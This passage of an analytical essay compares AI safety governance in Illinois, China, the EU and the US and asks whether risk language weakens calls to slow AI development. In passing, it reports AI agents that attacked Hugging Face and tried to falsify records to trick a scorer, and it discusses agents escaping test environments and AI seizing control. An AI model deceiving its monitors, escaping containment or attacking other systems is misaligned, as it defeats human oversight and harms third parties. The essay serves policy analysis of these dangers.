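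Under the Illinois law, a developer must publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of annual revenue for breaching its rules on AI models. The public cannot sue under the Illinois law.

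The engrossed bill's only ban on developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois applies to large developers that have not filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement mainly identifies the company and its contacts. Missing paperwork can therefore make it unlawful to operate a model, but the audit provisions do not require a developer to get a favourable result in order to operate one.

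The law's rules on incidents come closer to checking outcomes, since developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Under the engrossed text, loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Such an attack might still qualify as deception because the agents tried to falsify records. The law covers deception meant to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could dispute whether tricking a scorer meets that test.

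Enforcement may also encourage developers to promise less. A company that faces a penalty for breaking its own rule has a reason to replace a fixed threshold with a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards". The law lets a developer change its framework but requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Readers could then see that the developer had weakened a promise, but the next auditor would have to apply the weaker version.

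## China's classification and grading compared with Western risk tiers

Under the Illinois law, an auditor holds each developer to thresholds the developer chose for itself. Chinese officials prefer to define the grades themselves, using *fenlei fenji* ("classification and grading"), a method older than China's AI rules. They sort things by type (*fenlei*), then rank them by the harm that failure or misuse would do to national security, the public interest or individuals (*fenji*).

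### From networks to data to AI

China's State Council introduced graded protection for computer systems in 1994, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 made the multi-level protection scheme a legal duty for network operators. Under a 2020 national standard, operators grade their networks from 1 to 5 based on who would suffer, and how badly, if the network failed or an attacker damaged it.

| Who or what suffers | Ordinary damage | Serious damage | Especially serious damage |
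|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of individuals and organisations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| National security | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Even the worst damage to a person's rights therefore ranks below ordinary damage to national security. An accident that killed thousands of people would presumably count as damage to the public interest and could reach level 4. The operator proposes the level and, from level 2 upwards, must register the network with the police, who can object to the proposed level.

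The Data Security Law of 2021 extended the method to data. Regulators distinguish ordinary, "important" and "core" data, largely by the harm that a leak, theft or alteration would do to the same three interests. A genetic database covering much of the population would need much stronger protection than a hospital's canteen menus, which would be ordinary data.

The three interests appear again in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which promises timely action against AI risks that affect any of them. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has more power over online services, data and AI than any other Chinese regulator.

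### The first framework

TC260 describes its framework as based on "the notion of risk management". It divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Many entries, such as biased training data and made-up answers, would be familiar to readers of NIST's framework. Unfamiliar ones include foreign export restrictions that could cut off chips, listed under supply chain risks, and propaganda campaigns that interfere in a country's internal affairs, listed under "cognitive" risks.

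The framework covers the two catastrophes that most worry AI researchers. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. TC260 groups the weapons risk with gambling and drug crime, and classes the risk of AI seizing control as ethical, alongside discrimination and changing views on employment and fertility.

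A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with remedies. For weapons, it recommends that providers remove features that people might abuse and trace who uses their systems. A separate recommendation is to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. For AI that tries to seize control, the only technical remedy in the table is emergency control measures for systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. That remedy would not cover a research model that escaped from a developer's own servers. This is good evidence of normalization, because TC260 describes an extreme danger in plain words and then assigns it a remedy meant for ordinary emergencies.

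The first framework only sketched the grading. It proposed to grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and to register those whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reached a threshold, which it did not set.

### Five levels of risk

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the framework's five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on how and where people use the AI, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is.

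These criteria would grade a system by both its use and its capability, whereas the EU grades products by use and regulates general-purpose models by capability. In principle, this suits general-purpose models better than the EU's tiers do, because a model that learned to design viruses could move up a level even if its purpose stayed the same. But regulators cannot apply the criteria consistently until someone decides how to measure intelligence and how much weight to give it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a national grading standard ten days after publishing the framework. It describes the grading system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic".

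The new version also adds a class of "derivative" risks, which are the wider effects of large-scale adoption, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. It covers catastrophic risks in more detail than the first version did. It warns that extremists could obtain knowledge about weapons through AI systems that retrieve outside documents. It suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations to address loss of human control, and an appendix puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI.

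The framework's remedies are uneven. It warns that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. Its remedy is to better assess how security flaws spread, an answer that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

Chinese commentators have stressed the framework's treatment of extreme risks. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. A researcher quoted by China Daily (2025) said its higher aim was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term continuity of humankind. China Daily is a state newspaper, so the quotation is better evidence of what officials want to say than of what they would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

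Neither version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is binding. The CAC calls the second version a "technical document" in an announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into standards and rules much faster than the United States will with NIST's framework. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and the standards on labelling AI-generated content are already in force.

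### The rules that bind companies

China's binding AI rules mostly concern services for the public. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details of the algorithms with the CAC. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of such services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* describes a filing system that developers of large models must go through before offering products. In practice, this system works much like a licence.

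The assessment focuses on content. Under a 2024 TC260 document, providers were to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first being violations of "core socialist values", and to achieve acceptable answers in at least 90% of sampled cases. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chinese approach as putting control before transparency, which fits these priorities.

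Since 15 July 2026, separate rules have covered services that imitate human personality, such as companion chatbots. The CAC's December 2025 draft required these services to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. It also required a security assessment for services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect.

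Chinese regulators can keep an AI product off the market, a power that American regulators mostly lack. But the generative AI measures exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything under these measures, and the EU's tiers have a similar gap.

### Three ways of ranking risk

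The table compares the EU's pyramid and the NIST framework with both the voluntary and the binding parts of the Chinese approach.

| | China: Framework 2.0 | China: rules on public services | EU risk tiers | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is graded | Risks of AI applications | Services, mainly by their influence on the public | Uses of AI | Nothing centrally; organisations rank their own risks |
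| Harm protected against | Harm to the nation, the public and individuals | Political and social instability, harm to users | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems |
| Who assigns the grade | Regulators in each sector, if they adopt the system | Regulators set the triggers, and providers apply them | Legislators write the list, and providers apply it | The organisation |
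| What follows | Recommended safeguards | Assessment and filing | Fixed legal duties | Whatever the organisation decides |
| Outright bans | None | Certain content, such as incitement to subvert the state | Ten practices | None |

The same product can rank very differently in the EU and China, so a company that assumed "high-risk" meant roughly the same thing in both places would prepare the wrong product for inspection. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk in the EU. In China it would normally fall outside the filing rules, because an employer's internal tool has little influence on public opinion, although data protection law requires an impact assessment. A chatbot that discusses the news has only transparency duties under the EU's tiers, but the Chinese filing system was designed to cover such products.

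### Guo and Zhang on shared words

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the EU, the United States and China differ not only in policy but also in what they mean by the same words. In their account, the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that must remain politically stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and conclude that technical adjustments alone cannot align the three approaches.

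They tested the idea on official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, the Biden order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window of 15 terms through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. To measure whether two terms, x and y, appeared together more often than chance would predict, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information:

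NPMI = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. Suppose "safety" occurs in 100 of 10,000 windows, "health" in 200, and both in 50. If the terms were unrelated, we would expect both in two windows, so the actual count is 25 times the expected number. The score is log₂ 25 ÷ (−log₂ 0.005), or about 0.61. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the terms always appear together.

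Guo and Zhang also counted how many other terms each term was linked to. They treat the terms linked to other well-connected terms as the core of enforcement.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High-risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Core of enforcement | Conformity assessment, outside assessors | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
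| Closest to "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

The EU results are the most convincing. "Health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows, and the enforcement terms match the AI Act's procedures. The Chinese enforcement terms also match real rules, but most are terms from the labelling rules, so one or two documents may account for much of the result.

The American result for "safety" is very weak. Because the window moves one term at a time, a single occurrence of a word can appear in up to 15 windows. Guo and Zhang count "robustness" in 15 windows, which suggests that it occurs only once in the US texts. A single sentence may therefore be their main evidence that Americans understand AI safety as an engineering property.

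Guo and Zhang's figures do not set *anquan* apart as the "super-node" they say joins technical and political matters. *Anquan* has the same share of possible links (0.286) as "safety" has in the EU and US networks. On their measure of how often a term connects others, *anquan* scores 0.051, about the same as "safety" in the US texts and well below the 0.093 for "safety" in the EU texts. The Chinese word also covers both "safety" and "security", which the English networks count separately, so some of the fusion that Guo and Zhang attribute to Chinese institutions comes from the language.

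They acknowledge that policy texts may differ from enforcement. The legal rules support their general point better than the network does, since a European assessor and a Chinese content regulator look for different failures. But not every danger is "incommensurable". TC260's warning about non-experts and weapons is close to OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk, and signatories of the EU's code must address help with such weapons as one of four risks.

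### Does riskification fit China?

The Chinese framework has the main features of Corry's model, in which officials run a long-term programme to manage the conditions that make harm possible. TC260 traces danger to poor data, software flaws and faults that spread when companies reuse a model. It recommends changing these conditions throughout a system's life and promises to keep updating the measures.

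However, scholars developed the concept of riskification partly to distinguish managing risks from defending against threats, and Chinese officials do both with one set of grades. National security is at the top of the scale, and the police supervise the network scheme. The AI framework also identifies adversaries, including terrorists and countries that restrict exports. Looking for exceptional measures does not help much to tell the two apart either, because censorship and police registration are ordinary administration in China, so officials can treat a subject as a security matter without suspending normal rules.

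Judged by what justifies its measures, the Chinese state has so far riskified political speech more thoroughly than AI catastrophe. Its content rules are precautionary, since a provider must test its chatbot before launch even if nobody has shown that it would cause unrest. For catastrophic risks, TC260 offers recommendations within a framework whose principles include prioritising "the innovative development of AI". That is closer to normal politics, where officials weigh a danger against other goals.

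Some Chinese writers want this to change. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, argues that researchers treat AI too much like an ordinary social risk. He proposes planning for an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident, with safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and redundant safeguards. His article is not policy, but the safety margins he recommends would bring the treatment of catastrophe much closer to riskification in Corry's sense.

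### What the shared words allow

A shared vocabulary makes technical exchange easier. A December 2024 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, drew on international experience to propose a cycle of governance, risk identification, assessment and response. The cycle is close enough to NIST's four functions that staff trained in one could follow the other. China Daily quotes Hong as saying that the second AI framework brings China further into line with international norms such as "trustworthy AI".

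Governments can cooperate without agreeing on everything that counts as safety. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government could accept that principle without adopting the other's views on censorship or civil rights. Methods for testing whether a model helps people make weapons would be a similarly narrow subject, although sharing the most sensitive results would carry risks.

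China's main diplomatic project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is much broader. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, with Shanghai as its tentative base, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that it had no Western signatories and few African ones, and saw it as more about optics than clear commitments. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the CAC would keep its own regulatory system while the organisation represented China and its allies abroad. If so, members need not adopt Chinese grading, and their signatures are poor evidence that China's categories are spreading.

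Qi Haotian (2025), a political scientist at Peking University, classifies international AI relationships by how high the risk is and how easily people can identify it. He argues that when two sides judge the level of risk differently, they also differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the safeguards they adopt. Calling something a "major risk" in both languages would not remove that difference, so a common vocabulary may not be enough.

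"Loss of control" is the phrase most likely to mislead. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. In the first Chinese framework, the phrase can mean a fault in a self-driving car or a financial system. That framework treats AI escaping human authority as a separate risk, which it calls "uncontrollable". In the second framework, "loss of control" also covers the spread of dangerous knowledge about weapons.

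This matters for the dialogue that the United States and China announced after a Trump-Xi summit in September 2026. The dialogue includes a channel for AI incidents. According to Axios, the US government called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

The channel can work without a common name, but it needs a common list of events to report. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company's servers should be on that list, since both governments can recognise such an event and have reason to fear it. If they instead agree to report "AI safety incidents", Chinese officials could reasonably include a chatbot that spreads forbidden political content, and American officials could reasonably leave it out.

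## Does risk language weaken calls for restraint?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one outright. Rival companies accepted parts of his plan, but President Trump rejected the slowdown. Critics of risk language would have predicted that outcome, but it would also be expected if companies want revenue and governments want to beat their rivals.

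### Three hypotheses

*Dampening* is the hypothesis that risk language itself weakens calls for restraint. Because a risk sounds like something to manage, a demand to stop a dangerous project gradually becomes a demand for safeguards.

According to the *interests* hypothesis, commercial and geopolitical competition decides the outcome, and companies and governments then choose whichever vocabulary suits them. On this view, they would refuse to slow down no matter what anyone called the danger.

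Defenders of risk language hold the *enabling* hypothesis. People who disagree about how bad AI could be can still agree that it carries risks, so they can ask for restraint together. Risk language also provides things a rule can refer to, such as thresholds and tests.

| Hypothesis | Expected of calls in risk language | Expected reason for refusing | Expected effect of threat language |
|---|---|---|---|
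| Dampening | They ask for less than the danger warrants | The risk is manageable | Stronger limits on development |
| Interests | They succeed only where they cost little | A rival would win | Limits on rivals |
| Enabling | They attract wide support and lead to specific demands | The proposed rule is flawed or premature | Less agreement, and measures that are hard to sustain |

More than one explanation can be partly true. A president might refuse a slowdown because of China, and talk of managed risk might then make the refusal easier to defend.

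### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, uses the word "risk" twice and never uses "threat". It warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Nine months earlier, the statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition, which the Center for AI Safety described as a moratorium.

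Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, made the best case for dampening in a clause-by-clause critique of the letter. He objected to its opening statement that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He argued that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge's chance of collapse would close it. He also thought that "emerging risks" could mean either agents escaping from test environments or machines replacing humanity. A reader who assumed the milder meaning would find "security measures" a reasonable answer and conclude that normal techniques could solve the problem.

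The blogger thezvi reproduces the letter and the critique in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He agrees that the wording is soft but defends it because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether to act now. The signatories' comments support him. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which survival depends on slowing down. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted the option of an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee signed but said he did not favour stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and would have been much less likely to do so if it had compared their products to a collapsing bridge.

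The letter therefore gives some support to both dampening and enabling. Some signatories signed a weaker demand than they would have written alone, and that demand attracted others who would have refused a stronger one.

By one count that thezvi quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of publication, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The wording cannot explain why the rate at Anthropic was about five times the rate at Google, since employees at both companies had the same text in front of them. Anthropic's staff may have been more willing to sign because its chief executive and several of its co-founders had signed, and because the company attracts people who worry about AI.

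### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He justified this in risk language, saying that "risk prevention" needed time to keep up. Risk language can evidently be used to make a plain demand for restraint, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of dampening.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the time gained. He now argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

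His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, an idea he took partly from bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. His use of the banking model supports the enabling hypothesis, since risk regulation gave him a ready-made way to check whether companies keep their promises.

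Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that people could make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

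Dario Amodei's position is the clearest case of a refusal to stop that rests partly on risk management. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, so that belief is important to his argument. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe that operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier. If so, the company's interests came first and its risk language followed from them. But the belief is also a claim about the technology, whose truth doesn't depend on his wording, and he could still hold it if he called AI an existential threat.

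The November essay also makes a stronger demand than the July letter. Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles, including risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He evidently saw no conflict between familiar risk procedures and a limit on development.

State lawmakers provide further evidence against the idea that risk language weakens calls for restraint. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI (presumably those of California, New York and Illinois) told the companies that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They had written these laws but were still not convinced that procedures were enough.

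### The replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei on pacing and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, the one step in the plan that a company can take without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he had already said in July that AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden". Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

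In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by competing, although all would do better if they cooperated. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and would give up $50 billion by slowing down. If it slows alone, the probability of a catastrophe that destroys the company falls by one percentage point. This saves it only $10 billion in expected losses (1% of $1 trillion), so it keeps racing. If all developers slow down together and the probability falls by ten points, each saves $100 billion, more than the $50 billion it gives up.

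The lone developer would change its decision only if more alarming language convinced it that slowing down by itself would cut the probability of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. Such language could have more effect on governments, which can make every developer slow down at once and have reason to count the harm to everyone else.

Trump reportedly answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. Its suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

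Both replies rest on competition, and neither includes the claim that the risk is under control. This favours the interests hypothesis, but Alberto is a commentator quoting brief remarks, and leaders don't always give their real reasons in public.

### The White House accord

Two weeks or so after the essay appeared, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They had an answer to the summer's incidents, but it concerned internal controls rather than speed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits":

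- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

None of these layers obliges a company to slow down, and the accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or a single testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding". An auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended". Michael Power criticised this kind of audit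 for replacing examination of the danger itself.

Trump had rejected a slowdown for the sake of winning before he signed anything, and the vocabulary of control seems to have then given him a way to respond to public concern. The outcome still resembles dampening, since people asked for a slower pace and received a system of controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move towards lighter regulation than the government's June policy. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees it as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

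The accord still gave Amodei part of what he wanted, because outside evaluation was the first step of his plan. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. Such controls could support a future slowdown, since nobody can enforce one without knowing what companies are training.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a definition within 60 days. According to Crowell & Moring, the White House wanted a term that captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The campaigners of 2025 had used almost the same word for the technology they wanted to prohibit, so in official American usage a ban on "super intelligence" could now mean a ban on chatbots. The government chose vocabulary to suit its policy,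 as the interests hypothesis predicts, though the choice also suggests that the White House thinks words have effects.

### Threat language in June

Trump's executive order of 2 June on AI innovation and security used the language of threats. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the order's aims of hardening computer systems against "external threats" and protecting American technology from "theft by adversaries". Yet the order relied mainly on voluntary review of frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it.

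PPC Land (2026) presents Trump's order as a return to the safety review that he had abolished on his first day in office. His order and President Biden's both concern what developers of advanced models should disclose to the US government. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' analysis, "risk" accounted for 42.24% of all codings in Biden's order, which made reporting compulsory. Trump spoke of adversaries and made his scheme voluntary. If risk language strongly held back regulation, one would expect the opposite. But the presidents differed in much more than vocabulary, so the comparison cannot show that risk language produced the heavier duty.

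The government also took much more forceful action that month, using export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the suspension lasted for weeks and that the rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also delayed.

The export restriction is the best evidence that treating AI as a threat can produce fast, exceptional measures. By mid-October, by contrast, the European Commission had not yet used its power to recall a model. But export controls only determine who may use a technology, so Anthropic could keep training new models while foreigners waited for access to the old ones. The restriction was meant to protect an American lead, and it would not have satisfied anyone who wanted development to slow.

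In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. They promised to act together against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). At the time, the planned US-China channel for AI incidents was not yet working. Partners agree more easily than rivals, so this contrast is weak evidence about the effect of risk language. It does suggest that governments act more readily on AI dangers they can attribute to others.

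European policy also uses security language. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Mügge argues that security and geopolitical aims have entered rules that the EU presents as ordinary market regulation. If he is right, Europe and the United States do not offer a clean contrast between risk language and threat language. Europe's security concerns also tend to favour technological sovereignty, which requires building more AI.

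### The case for preferring risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend framing AI as a risk because they expect this to make policy easier to sustain and international agreement easier to reach. They argue that governments that frame AI as a threat divert resources from other priorities and may race harder to develop it. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. In an extreme case, a country that feared losing the race might attack a rival's data centres.

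The events of June fit this argument well, because the threat was foreign and the remedy was to keep foreigners out. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also acknowledge that risk language can create a constant, diffuse sense of insecurity and make danger seem a normal condition of life, which is close to what critics mean by normalization.

More importantly for restraint, they concede that while reporting rules can pass through normal politics, a system in which governments register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. Someone who believes that only such a system could prevent a catastrophe therefore has a reason to reject their advice.

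They would reply that a government's fear for its own security can protect other countries too. A state that worries about biological weapons may require its developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which benefits everyone. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the international ban came afterwards. On this view, the danger a government has in mind and its response to that danger matter most. The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogies and possible scenarios. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed language and did not measure its effects.

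### How dangerous experts think AI is

A survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, gives some idea of how far regulation lags behind expert concern. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback from the others between rounds. It covered 24 categories of AI risk over five years and defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic losses, or comparable harm to society.

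TechTarget reports the results:

- On current trends, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.
- With better mitigation, five categories still exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.
- All 24 categories carried at least a 5% chance.

Wasil and colleagues proposed limiting the probability of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe to 1 in 100,000. A 10% chance is 10,000 times as high, although their limit has no fixed period and the survey's definition of catastrophe is wider. No AI law or agreement discussed so far sets a maximum probability.

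The figures need careful handling. A loss of $100 billion is within the range of a very destructive hurricane, so a 10% chance of "catastrophe" is not a 10% chance of a million deaths. The categories also overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a probability of exactly 10%, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If the same few events accounted for all the categories, the figure could be little more than 10%. Experts who agree to take such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues.

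The survey offers some evidence against the dampening hypothesis. Its organisers asked about "risks" throughout, and the experts still judged catastrophe to be fairly likely. However, they might have given even higher figures if asked about "threats", and ministers who know less about AI may react differently to the word "risks".

The gap between the experts' estimates and the law fits more than one explanation. Russell Twilligear, who heads AI research at a content company, told TechTarget that regulators would respond aggressively to such figures in aviation or nuclear power but that people don't see AI as catastrophic. That would fit dampening, but he also said that nobody wants to slow down and lose the race, which fits the interests hypothesis just as well.

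### Separating words from everything else

The accord and the June export restriction differed in their vocabulary, targets and legal basis, and in the events that prompted them, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of the words. Every comparison between real policies has this problem, because people choose their vocabulary and their measures at the same time and often for the same reasons.

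Experiments can test whether calling a danger a "risk" rather than a "threat" weakens support for restraint. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came fairly close in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias. However, the headlines described different dangers. The study did not compare "risk" with "threat" for the same danger, or test whether the wording changed support for stopping a project.

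To test this directly, researchers could give all participants the same evidence about a model and the same proposal to halt its training. Half would read about a "catastrophic risk" and half about an "existential threat". The researchers would ask whether participants preferred a halt or further safeguards, then ask again after telling them that a foreign rival would carry on. A large difference between the groups would support dampening. If support for the halt collapsed in both groups after the news about the rival, that would support the interests hypothesis.

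If about half of the participants favoured a halt, the researchers would need roughly 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. They could easily recruit that many members of the public, but it would be very hard to do so among the small number of officials and executives who decide whether a frontier model goes ahead. Those decision-makers might respond to the wording quite differently from the public.
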